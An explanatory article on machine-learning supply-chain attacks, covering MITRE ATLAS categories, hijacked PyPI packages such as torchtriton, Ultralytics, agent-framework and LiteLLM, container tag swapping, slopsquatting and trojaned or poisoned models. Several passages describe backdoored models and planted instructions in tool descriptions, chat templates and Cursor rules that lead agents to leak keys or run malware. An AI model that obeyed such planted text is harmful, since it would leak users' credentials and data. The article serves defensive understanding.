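# Compromise of the machine-learning supply chain: tampered libraries, poisoned data, trojaned models and hardware

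## What is an AI supply chain, and what does it mean to compromise it?

An AI supply chain is the set of parts, from chips to training data, that other people make and a developer assembles into an AI system. Supply-chain compromise means tampering with one of those parts before its user receives it, so that the user brings the attacker's changes into their own system. The method is older than today's AI. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program from SolarWinds, and customers installed the updates as they would any others. The tampering affected about 18,000 organisations, and the US government later named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, as responsible. Officials confirmed a compromise at fewer than ten federal agencies, which suggests that the attackers used only a small part of the access they had gained.

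AI systems are software, so they are exposed in the same way. They also have parts that Orion lacked, most importantly models whose behaviour comes from training data rather than code written by a programmer.

### The parts of one application

Suppose a small retailer wants an AI assistant to answer customers' emails. The assistant reads a message, looks up the order and sends a reply. The retailer's staff may write a few hundred lines of code for this, but nearly everything else comes from outside the company.

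The supply chain starts with hardware, a server that the retailer rents from a cloud company and never sees. The server has a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The chip's manufacturer supplies the low-level software that runs it.

That server runs a framework such as PyTorch, which provides the mathematical operations for training and running models. The framework comes as a package, a bundle of reusable code that developers download from a registry, a public store of packages. For the programming language Python, the registry is usually PyPI. Most packages have dependencies, which are other packages they need to work, and the installer normally fetches these automatically, along with their own dependencies. The retailer might also install LiteLLM, a package that lets one program call many companies' models and that was compromised twice in 2026.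 Once the installer finishes, the server holds code from many people unknown to the retailer.

Developers then usually pack the program and all its packages into a container image, a single file that runs the same way on any server. Images are stored in their own registries, and users request them by name and tag. Anyone who can write to the registry can reassign a tag to a different image.

The model is the main difference between this application and an older one. The retailer downloads a pretrained model from a public store such as Hugging Face. The download is mainly a file of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are adjusted during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The retailer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller dataset, here a few years of customer emails. Data also comes from suppliers. Whoever trained the original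 model probably used text from across the web, and the retailer may pay a labelling firm to mark which emails are complaints.

Finally, the assistant needs agent tools, which are programs, plug-ins or skills that an AI agent can call to act on other systems. One looks up orders and another sends email, and each holds a password or access token for the system it works on. Many agent tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services.

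Most of these parts come through a release pipeline, the automated steps that build, test, sign and publish software. An attacker who gets into a supplier's pipeline can publish a tampered version under the supplier's real name.

Users can check a file they receive by its hash or its signature. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so a matching hash shows that the file is the expected one. Developers who pin a package fix its exact version, and ideally its hash, so that the installer rejects anything else. The maker computes a signature with a secret key, and anyone can verify it to confirm that the holder of the key approved the file. A harmful file can still pass both checks. If an attacker controls the pipeline that signs the files, for example, the tampered version gets a valid signature.

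### How MITRE classifies the compromise

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, gives security teams a shared vocabulary for such attacks. MITRE is a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. Its catalogue sorts attacks by tactic, the attacker's goal at a given stage, and by technique, a way of reaching that goal. The tactic that matters most here is initial access, which means gaining a first foothold in the target's systems.

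AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) is one of the techniques for initial access. MITRE created the entry in May 2021 as ML Supply Chain Compromise and limits it to the "unique portions of the AI supply chain". The July 2026 edition lists six sub-techniques.

| Sub-technique | What the attacker tampers with | Added | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | GPUs, other specialised chips, embedded devices | 2021 | Feasible |
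| AI Software | Frameworks, libraries and their dependencies, notebooks, configuration files | 2021 | Realized |
| Data | Public datasets, private datasets and their labels | 2021 | Realized |
| Model | Downloaded models, often the base for fine-tuning | 2021 | Realized |
| Container Registry | Images that replace the originals under the same name or tag | 2024 | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool | A tool's description, its code or the responses it returns | 2026 | Realized |

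MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced the ratings in September 2025 to describe the evidence for each technique. There are three levels. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which security staff play the attacker, or in another demonstration on a realistic AI system. Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident. One incident is enough for the top rating, so "Realized" doesn't indicate how common an attack is or how much damage it does.

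MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, an older and much broader catalogue of intrusions into computer systems. Its entry for Supply Chain Compromise, T1195, covers tampering with a product or its delivery before the final customer receives it. The entry has three sub-techniques, which cover software dependencies and development tools, the software supply chain in general, and hardware. None is specifically for datasets or trained models. MITRE lists the matching ATT&CK entry for many ATLAS techniques, such as T1078 for Valid Accounts. It lists none for AI Supply Chain Compromise, although a tampered AI library would fit under T1195.

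MITRE links case studies to techniques without marking which case studies a rating is based on, so connecting any of them to the Data and Model ratings is an inference.

Two cases stand out under Data, both real incidents that changed how a working system behaved. In one, somebody generated "mutant" variants from a sample of a common ransomware family and uploaded them to a platform from which security vendors drew samples. Several vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware, even though most of the files would not run. In the other, users coordinated to feed racist language to Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and it repeated that language to other people. MITRE records no break-in to a computer in either case. Tay also fits the idea of a supply chain only loosely, because the tampered "component" was the bot's own conversation with the public.

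The evidence under Model is thinner than the rating suggests. The linked cases include these:

- Researchers put a hidden trigger into models inside Android apps, but a victim would still have had to install the altered app.
- In the PoisonGPT exercise, researchers uploaded a model with a false fact edited into it, under a name one letter away from the original's.
- A researcher set up fake company accounts on Hugging Face, and employees of those companies joined and uploaded their models to them.
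- Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered an abandoned Hugging Face account name and showed that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would deploy its replacement model.
- One case lays out, step by step, an attack through the chat template that comes with a model, the pattern into which software fits a conversation before the model reads it.
- Intruders did reach computing clusters that their owners had left open to the internet, and some left cryptocurrency miners behind. The clusters held Hugging Face tokens with which an attacker *could* have replaced an organisation's models.

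MITRE does not report in any of these six that a criminal or a state delivered a tampered model to a victim. A better example, elsewhere in the catalogue, is the security company ReversingLabs' discovery of two model files on Hugging Face that opened a connection to an attacker's machine when loaded. MITRE classes this as an incident but links it to the parent technique, and it does not identify anyone who loaded the files. Real attackers have certainly published malicious models, but the catalogue does not show how many victims they reached that way.

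### Code that runs, and behaviour that a model has learned

The payload is the part of a tampered component that does the attacker's work. Whether it gives access to anything depends on its form.

Some payloads are code that runs on the victim's computer, with the victim's permissions, when the victim installs the package or opens the file. The code may be a credential stealer, which takes passwords, keys and access tokens, or it may let the attacker control the computer remotely. A malicious model file can carry this kind of payload because some file formats, notably Python's pickle, let a file run code as it loads. The researcher with the fake Hugging Face accounts embedded a remote-control program in a model and uploaded the altered version. Loading the model started the program, which let him search the victim's environment for keys. The attack did not depend on the model's answers, and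 the model went on working normally.

Other payloads are behaviours built into the model itself. An attacker can change a model's weights directly, or can alter the training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants, which is called data poisoning. A trojaned model has hidden behaviour of this kind, often activated by a particular input pattern called a trigger. A computer that loads such a model runs no foreign program, only the same arithmetic as before with different weights.

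A tampered model may give an attacker little access, as PoisonGPT shows. Researchers edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard test, differed from the original's by 0.1 per cent, so a user comparing the two on that test would not have noticed the edit. The edit could have misled readers and embarrassed the model's makers, but it would not have given anyone access to the computer of a person who downloaded the model.

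In its definition of the technique, MITRE notes that an attacker sometimes needs "secondary access" to carry an attack through. The entry does not elaborate, but the Android case is an example. After the altered model is on the phone, the attacker still has to place the visual trigger in front of the phone's camera.

The difficulty of that second step, turning learned behaviour into access, depends on what the application connects the model to. Suppose the retailer's pretrained model is trojaned. If the assistant only drafts replies for an employee to approve, the attacker can at most produce a bad draft. If it can read the order database and send email by itself, a trigger might make it send customer records to the attacker, who can deliver the trigger simply by writing to customer service. In the chat-template case, the attacker does not have to send a message. MITRE describes a trigger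 chosen so that the victim's ordinary use sets it off, after which a model with access to tools sends data to an outside address and finishes the user's task as usual.

The ratings for model tampering follow the same pattern. MITRE rates Embed Malware (putting code into a model file) as Realized, but Poison AI Model (altering what the weights do) as only Demonstrated. However, it rates Training Data Poisoning as Realized, and both Data cases above are linked to that technique.

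The distinction applies to payloads, and a single part in the table can carry both kinds. A dataset can contain ordinary malware as well as misleading examples, and one model file can hold both malicious code and trojaned weights. Finding and removing the code therefore doesn't show whether the weights are trojaned.

### A new risk, or ordinary software security?

People who work on these attacks disagree about whether they form a new kind of risk. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) argues for treating them separately because traditional security models "remain essential" but miss attack paths that AI introduces. Cunningham and Dotter write for MITRE, which has an interest in a separate catalogue, but their argument doesn't depend on that. Software security relies heavily on examining code, and a trojaned model has no suspicious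 line of code to find. Existing tools also have a gap. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, a page in its D3FEND catalogue of defences, repeats the ATLAS definition but lists no digital artefacts, which would link the technique to things defenders can monitor.

The opposing view is that this is ordinary software security applied to AI. Attackers target AI packages as they target any others, by stealing a maintainer's credentials or registering a confusing name. MITRE explains that users got torchtriton, a malicious package with the same name as a PyTorch component, because the installer prioritized PyPI over other sources. That failure didn't depend on machine learning. On this view, a separate category may even do harm if it draws money towards defending against exotic attacks on weights while developers leave their packages unpinned and their access tokens exposed.

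The sceptics have the stronger case when the payload is code, because the entry points, the thefts and most of the remedies are familiar. Their argument is much weaker for learned behaviour, because a user can verify every hash and signature and still not know what the model will do when it encounters a trigger. Agent tools don't fit neatly into either category. MITRE describes a real email tool containing ordinary malicious code that secretly copied every outgoing message to an attacker. It also describes a demonstration in which a tool's written description contained instructions for the agent to read the user's private keys and hand them over. That payload was a few sentences of English, which a conventional program would have ignored.

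## How does a tampered library or container image let an attacker in?

A tampered library lets an attacker in only when its code runs on the victim's computer. Installing a package doesn't always run its code, but some packages can run code even if nobody uses them. Who is exposed therefore depends on both how the attacker got the package onto the machine and when its code runs.

### When a package's code runs

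Python packages can run code at three moments: when a developer installs the package, when a program imports it, and when Python itself starts.

Whether installing a package runs any code depends on the package's format. A wheel is already built, so the installer only copies its files into place. A source distribution still has to be built, which can mean running a setup script written by the package's author with the permissions of whoever is installing it. OSV's *MAL-2026-4183* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes a case from May 2026 in which a package called openclaw-agent replaced the normal install command with one that ran its own code. Its author meant it to open a backdoor and steal data, although the code analysts examined did not send out the contents of sensitive files.

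The second moment is import, when a program loads a package to use its functions. Python then runs the package's opening file, including any code hidden there. A developer who installs such a package but never imports it is safe from this kind of payload. It is hard to be sure that a package is never imported, though, because importing one package usually imports several of its dependencies as well.

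The third moment is when Python starts, whether or not anything uses the package. Each time it starts, Python reads the .pth files in site-packages, the folder where it keeps installed packages. Packages use these files to tell Python where else to look for code, but KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* explains that Python also runs any line in them that begins with the word "import". A wheel that runs nothing during installation can still leave a .pth file behind, and the payload then runs the next time anything starts Python in that environment. That might be a test suite, a code editor checking for errors in the background, or the installer pip, which is itself a Python program.

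OSV's *MAL-2026-5299* (2026) records this method in pantheon-agents, a malicious package listed in June 2026. The payload can run even if the library is installed but never used. The method also complicates clean-up. KBY Technologies reports that, in a case described below, the security company JFrog found that removing the package with pip starts Python and so runs the payload again.

### Why AI libraries attract attackers

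A machine that runs AI software is often a valuable target for attackers. It may hold credentials for a cloud account, keys for paid models and tokens for a store such as Hugging Face, and it may have expensive GPUs attached. Some libraries, such as LiteLLM, often hold keys for several model companies at once. In 2026 an attacker used a stolen publishing token to upload credential-stealing releases of LiteLLM to PyPI, as PyPI (2026) reported.

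AI libraries also spread quickly to people who never chose them, because other packages depend on them. The requirement is often loose, such as "version 1.26 or later", which lets the installer take a new release as soon as it appears. Build servers, the machines that run release pipelines, often install everything afresh for each job, so they can pick up a bad release within minutes. These servers also tend to hold the credentials for publishing software and changing cloud systems.

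It is harder to show that attackers want AI credentials specifically. The agent-framework stealer of November 2026 searched for Hugging Face tokens and settings with "OPENAI" in their names, but most of its targets would be useful in an attack on any developer, such as Git and Docker passwords, keys for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and anything labelled "TOKEN" or "SECRET". Attackers may target AI developers mainly because they are developers with wide access to cloud services.

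### Getting users to install the wrong package

The simplest way to deliver a tampered package is to register it under a name that other people will try to install. The attacker doesn't need to steal an account or break into a system.

The best-known AI case involved torchtriton, a component of PyTorch's nightly version, an experimental build released daily. PyTorch distributed torchtriton from its own package index but had not registered the name on PyPI. Someone else registered it there and uploaded a malicious package. According to PyTorch's account, pip fetched that package because it gave precedence to PyPI. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. The attack affected people who installed the nightly version on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December 2022, but not users of the stable version.

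The malicious package contained a program that collected the following:

- the computer's name, the user's name, the current folder and the addresses of the servers it used to look up internet names
- all environment variables, the settings that a system passes to its programs, in which developers often store keys and passwords
- two system files, one listing known computers and the other listing user accounts
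- the user's Git settings and the contents of the folder that holds SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines
- the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder

It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, but almost any key or password file is smaller than that. It sent everything out disguised as encrypted DNS queries, the requests a computer makes to look up an internet address. Networks generally have to let DNS traffic through, so attackers often use it to smuggle data out.

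According to PyTorch, this payload ran only when code explicitly imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. Some people therefore had the malicious file on their machines without running it. PyTorch did not say how many people installed it or how many lost data.

PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December and published its warning the next day. It told users to uninstall the nightly version and clear pip's stored copies. It withdrew the nightly packages that depended on torchtriton, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton, and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name. It also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the old name. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader said that they had no malicious intent and had deleted the data. Outsiders cannot verify the deletion. A harmless test of the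 weakness would have needed only something like the computer's name, but this program copied private keys.

Code written by a language model sometimes comes with instructions to install a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices the invented name can register it and wait for the model to output it for another user. This is called slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the older trick of registering a common misspelling of a package name.

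*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often models invent package names. The study had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the packages they named against the two languages' public registries. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7 per cent did not exist. The average rate was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the check would have counted an invented name as real if somebody had already registered it.

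An attacker has to guess an invented name in advance, so a random invention would be of little use. The researchers therefore took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43 per cent of cases and never in 39 per cent, so an attacker can find many of the useful names by asking a model the questions that developers ask. The percentages are less useful now because they describe models from 2023 and 2024, and newer coding agents can search a registry before they install anything.

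There is also evidence that people install packages with such names. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, found that models kept recommending a package called huggingface-cli. Hugging Face did have a command-line tool of that name, but developers installed it through a package with a different name. In late 2023, Lanyado registered the invented name and uploaded an empty package, which people downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. One of Alibaba's public research projects included it in its installation instructions. This was a researcher's test with a harmless package, so it shows that the route works but not that criminals use it widely.

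### Publishing under the real name

An attacker who controls the real package can reach even users who type its name correctly. Attackers can gain that control by hijacking the package's release pipeline, as happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, one of the most widely used packages for recognising objects in images.

Seth Larson, who analysed the attack for PyPI, traced it to two successive compromises. The attacker first got into the project's workflows on GitHub Actions, the GitHub service that ran its release pipeline. The attacker later used the project's PyPI API token, a secret string that lets a program upload new releases. The attack did not exploit a security flaw in PyPI itself. ReversingLabs, which examined the releases, found that the attacker got in by proposing a change to the project on GitHub. The project's automation ran part of the proposal's text as a command.

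Versions 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 were malicious. According to ReversingLabs, the maintainers meant 8.3.42 to be a clean replacement for 8.3.41, but they built it before they had found the cause, and the pipeline inserted the malicious code again. Versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 were clean. In the second stage of the attack, the attacker used the token to publish 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. PyPI has removed all four malicious versions.

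The payload was XMRig, a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero on the victim's machine. Monero's mining method is designed to suit ordinary processors, so the attacker may simply have wanted many computers, not AI developers' GPUs in particular. Mining is fairly easy to notice because it slows the machine down. The same access could have delivered a credential stealer that was harder to notice.

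An attacker with a stolen token also used to be able to add a new file to an old release that users had trusted for years. PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. Larson knows of no attacker who tried this, and suspects that attackers had not realised it was possible.

An update that makes a trusted package malicious is often called a rug pull. The term comes from cryptocurrency, where a promoter disappears with investors' money, so strictly it implies that the publisher was dishonest. Such a publisher can ship harmless releases for months until enough people depend on the package, then add the payload. Security companies also use the term loosely for trusted packages that somebody else has taken over. Both cases look the same to the victim, because the name, the account and the earlier versions are genuine and only the latest update is malicious.

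Microsoft's Durable Task package, which helps programs carry out long-running jobs, is an example of the looser kind. In May 2026 attackers used it to spread malware, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for release pipelines, found that even after the clean-up, attackers used the contributor account behind the 19 May PyPI attack again on 5 June to plant malicious files in a code repository. It suggested that either nobody had fully replaced the stolen credentials or a self-spreading program called Miasma had stolen the contributor's credentials a second time.

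The June files also used triggers that did not require the developer to install a package. Some started the malware when a developer opened the project folder in a code editor or began a session with Google's Gemini command-line tool. Another was a written rule for the coding assistant Cursor, intended to make it run the malware.

### Moving a container tag

A container image already holds a program and all its packages, so an attacker who replaces the image doesn't need any of the three moments above. The attacker's code can be the first thing that runs when the container starts. It can then use whatever the operator has given the container, which for an AI service often includes model keys, GPU access and a connection to the company's data.

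Registries identify each image by a digest, a hash of its contents. A tag such as "latest" is only a label that points to a digest. Developers publish ordinary updates by moving a tag to a different image, so the registry does not treat the move as an error. The "latest" tag is the default when the user gives none, and it can point to an old or malicious image.

After an attacker moves a tag to a different image, machines that already have the original keep using it until they fetch the tag again, so two servers with identical settings can run different code. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, checks the registry by default each time it starts a container tagged "latest", so a restart after a routine crash can bring in the attacker's image without anyone deciding to update. A user who requests an image by its digest instead of its tag gets that exact image or an error.

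All this requires write access to the registry, and a study by the security company Trend Micro suggests that such access can be easy to get (MITRE case AML.CS0028, dated September 2023). The researchers found more than 8,000 private container registries that their owners had exposed to the internet by mistake. About 70 per cent of them also let outsiders upload images. The images in the open registries contained more than 1,000 different AI models, which anybody could download without a password.

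An attacker could have downloaded one of these images, edited the model inside it and uploaded the altered image under the same name and tag. The owner's systems would then have deployed it as if it were the original. An image can thus deliver altered weights as well as malicious code.

The study counted open registries but did not check whether anyone had already replaced images in them, which fits MITRE's rating of the container route as Demonstrated rather than Realized. The figures come from a single search in 2023, so they may not describe registries today.

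### The agent-framework releases of November 2026

A more recent attack combined a hijacked release with a payload that ran when Python started. On 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of agent-framework on PyPI. Agent-framework is the official package for Microsoft Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents.

Microsoft has confirmed few details. It told the news site The Register that it had "made some repositories private while we investigate malicious content", according to KBY Technologies. ETN reports that Microsoft advised anyone who had installed the bad versions to rebuild their environment completely and replace every credential accessible from it. The timings and the description of the payload come from security companies that examined the files. PyPI's release history is consistent with their account, since it now shows neither bad version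 and lists 1.26.0, from 12 November, as the newest.

The first bad release, 1.26.1, appeared at 20:35 UTC. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which stayed up for about eight minutes. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the end slightly later, at roughly 21:20. The releases were therefore available for about 40 to 45 minutes in total.

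Both versions installed a .pth file, so the stealer ran whenever Python started. They also still depended on the framework's genuine core (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, 2026), and applications kept working normally. In the second version, the attacker restored one of Microsoft's original files and renamed the hidden file, which made the change harder to spot.

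According to the GitHub Advisory Database entry summarised in ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales*, the stealer recorded the computer's name, the user and the working folder. It then collected environment variables whose names suggested they held secrets, searched up to 60 files where developers keep credentials, and read the environment variables of up to 300 other running programs. It sent the results in one compressed bundle to webhook.site, a free service developers use to test web requests.

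The stealer also tried to obtain credentials that were not stored anywhere. Cloud companies increasingly let a program on their servers request a short-lived access token when it needs one, so that nobody has to store a password there. Any code running in the same job can make the same request. The stealer requested tokens for several Microsoft services, and its second version added GitHub Actions. StepSecurity warned, in comments reported by Help Net Security, that replacing stored passwords does not cancel tokens that a service has already issued.

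The files show what the stealer looked for, but nobody has published what it obtained. StepSecurity could not confirm that any service issued a token. According to KBY Technologies, JFrog also doubted that the theft fully worked, because the request to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for building software, was malformed and would have failed. The webhook.site address was also rejecting requests when JFrog checked it, so some of the stolen data may never have arrived. Victims can't rely on either failure, because the job's own access token could still have leaked through an environment variable, and nobody knows when the address began rejecting data.

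The number of victims is just as uncertain. News reports often mention the package's roughly 190,000 downloads a month, but Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) points out that this figure does not show how many people installed the bad versions. TechRadar scaled the usual daily downloads to the time the bad versions were available and got about 150. That roughly fits the first release alone, and the same rate over 45 minutes gives about 215. Both figures are guesses at downloads rather than victims, because some downloads would have been of older versions and some would have come from automated copying and scanning services. But a single compromised build server with permission to publish other software could matter more than a hundred compromised laptops.

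Nobody has explained how the attacker got permission to publish. The security company OX Security reported that version 1.26.2 came from the project's official account, so the first clean-up had removed the release but not the attacker's access. The Register suggested that someone had got into an administrator's account at Microsoft's GitHub organisation, but no one else has confirmed this. At the end of November the source code repository was still closed, and Microsoft could not say when it would reopen.

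## What happened in the two LiteLLM compromises of 2026?

The two attacks on LiteLLM are better understood than the one on agent-framework. In March 2026 attackers stole a publishing token through a security scanner and uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release pipeline to prevent a repeat. In October an attacker used an owner's GitHub token to make the rebuilt pipeline publish a third malicious version.

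### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

LiteLLM, an open-source program made by a company of the same name, lets developers use OpenAI's request format for more than 100 language models. It translates each request into the format the model's provider requires and can retry failed requests elsewhere.

Some developers use LiteLLM as a library inside a single program, which needs a key for each provider it calls. Organisations can also run it as a gateway, a server that forwards requests from all their applications to AI providers. The gateway stores the keys for every provider the organisation uses, controls what each user may do and tracks costs (ITPro, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, 2026). Employees then don't need their own provider keys, so fewer copies exist. But malicious code running on the gateway can read all the keys at once, and often gets a database password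 and access to a cloud account too.

LiteLLM is also widely used. ITPro puts its downloads at 97 million a month, and agent frameworks and MCP servers can bring it in as a dependency.

### March: from a security scanner to a publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner that checks software for known flaws. Developers often run it inside their release pipelines, where it may be able to read secrets.

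Intruders first got into the Trivy project in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials, but according to Trend Micro it later admitted that it had not replaced them all at once, which gave the intruders a chance to keep some access. On 19 March they used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious Trivy release on GitHub and in Docker registries. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that they also moved 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made step for running the scanner on GitHub. Projects that asked for an older version of that step could then get the malicious one. BoostSecurity attributes this attack and the one on LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP.

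LiteLLM's pipeline downloaded the newest version of the Trivy scanner each time it ran, without pinning a version or checking a hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. The pipeline therefore didn't need a moved tag to pick up the compromised scanner, and a routine security scan was enough to run the attackers' code.

That code could then read far more than a scanner needs. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named two weaknesses besides the unpinned scanner. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment on CircleCI, a service that runs such pipelines, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI, Docker and GitHub's container registry. Dholakia and Jaff's present understanding is that the theft happened through Trivy, and PyPI also traces the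 exposed token to it. BoostSecurity, which investigated from outside, could not confirm exactly how the token got out.

On 23 March the attackers registered an internet domain that resembled LiteLLM's own, to receive the stolen data (HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM supply chain attack* gives the date). The next day they uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). They uploaded both with the stolen token, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. Neither version had a matching release on GitHub. LiteLLM later confirmed that nobody had added malicious code to the main branch there, so a developer who read the public source code would have found nothing wrong.

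### How a bug exposed the malware

The two versions differed in when the payload ran. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the file that runs the gateway, so the payload ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 contained the same code and added a .pth file, which ran the payload whenever Python started. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the malware ran on installation, but LiteLLM's description of the files is more exact.

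The payload searched for SSH keys, cloud and Kubernetes credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, then encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers. It also installed a backdoor that regularly checked for another program to run. HiddenLayer found that when the payload ran in a Kubernetes cluster, it tried to install this backdoor on every machine in the cluster.

The .pth file made the attack more powerful but also exposed it. The payload started a new Python process, which read the .pth file on startup and launched the payload again. This cycle, called a fork bomb, repeated until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* treats it as a mistake by the attackers.

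Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, noticed the compromise when his machine stopped responding. The package had crashed inside the code editor Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). He traced the problem to the newly installed LiteLLM and published his findings. Version 1.82.7 had no .pth file and so could not have failed in this way. If the attackers had released only that version, they might have gone unnoticed for longer.

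The attackers also tried to slow the response. According to Integrity360's timeline, at 12:44 UTC they flooded the GitHub discussion of the attack with spam and used hijacked maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned".

### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM told its users that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Quarantine stops people from installing a package while PyPI investigates. But PyPI puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. Counting from 10:39, the quarantine began at about 13:11 UTC by PyPI's figure.

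Both figures are meant to cover the same period, so they can't both be right. PyPI's is more reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine, and it also fits the other evidence. Integrity360 dates McMahon's discovery to 11:48, 69 minutes after the upload, and the first user report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload. A 40-minute window would have closed before either event. LiteLLM doesn't explain in its posts how it arrived at its figure.

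LiteLLM's advice to users covers an even longer period. It applies to anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, by which time LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the files. This period of more than five hours includes time after the quarantine, so it is a cautious margin and does not contradict the shorter estimates.

The estimated number of downloads also depends on the window chosen. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions during the attack. At the same average rate, a 40-minute window would give about 31,000. The much larger numbers in some reports, such as JFrog's 480 million, are lifetime downloads of all versions.

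LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in two and a half hours. From this rate and its own count, PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of installations were unpinned and took the latest version. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned.

### The rebuilt release pipeline

LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions for a week. It replaced the affected credentials and brought in two security firms, Veria Labs and Google's Mandiant. The company compared releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with their source code on GitHub and found no sign of tampering. Version 1.83.0, the first release after the attack, came out on 30 March from a pipeline that the company had rebuilt "from scratch", according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*.

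The new pipeline addressed each of the three weaknesses Dholakia and Jaff had identified. Security scans now ran in a separate environment from the publishing credentials. The company pinned the ready-made GitHub steps in its pipeline, began pinning its other build tools, and planned a waiting period before adopting new versions. It also replaced the permanent PyPI token with Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts releases from a named pipeline and issues it a short-lived token, so there is no long-lived publishing token to steal.

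Other changes went beyond the March attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* reports that LiteLLM had moved publishing to a separate repository and made the tags of its Docker releases permanent, so that nobody could move them. LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images and added build provenance, a signed record of how and from what source the pipeline had built a release. An authorised engineer had to start each release, and a special account that worked only on one device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it.

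LiteLLM also made smaller changes. It deleted about 6,000 old branches, which an attacker might have misused, and began paying outside researchers who reported flaws.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

The second attack began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained a master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the team quickly noticed the error, overwrote the file's public history and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, so it would still work for anyone who had copied it before the history was overwritten.

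The agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes. LiteLLM gave the platform a token of the kind that GitHub's command-line program uses, belonging to one of the owners of its whole GitHub organisation. It could instead have created a separate account for the agents with access to only a few repositories.

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take this token, which gave them control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub issues such tokens after a user passes two-factor authentication. It normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but this token was exempt from those checks.

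The attacker then used this access to add code to internal repositories. The code exposed the secrets in LiteLLM's automated workflows, which gave the attacker similar tokens belonging to two engineers. The attacker also accessed several other internal systems, looking mainly for keys to AI providers' models.

With three people's tokens, the attacker could make a change look like ordinary work by several colleagues. They first proposed a change to the release repository that would make it fetch LiteLLM's code from their own repository. The proposal failed because few people were allowed to approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the change.

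The last obstacle was getting the release approved. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily suspended the rule about the office device so that it could publish bug fixes more often. Any two engineers could now publish a release together, so the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October, and the malicious Docker images followed at 11:46. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00. PyPI stopped offering the package at 13:23, but the images stayed on Docker Hub until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to its account there. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, compared with PyPI's count of more than 119,000 in March.

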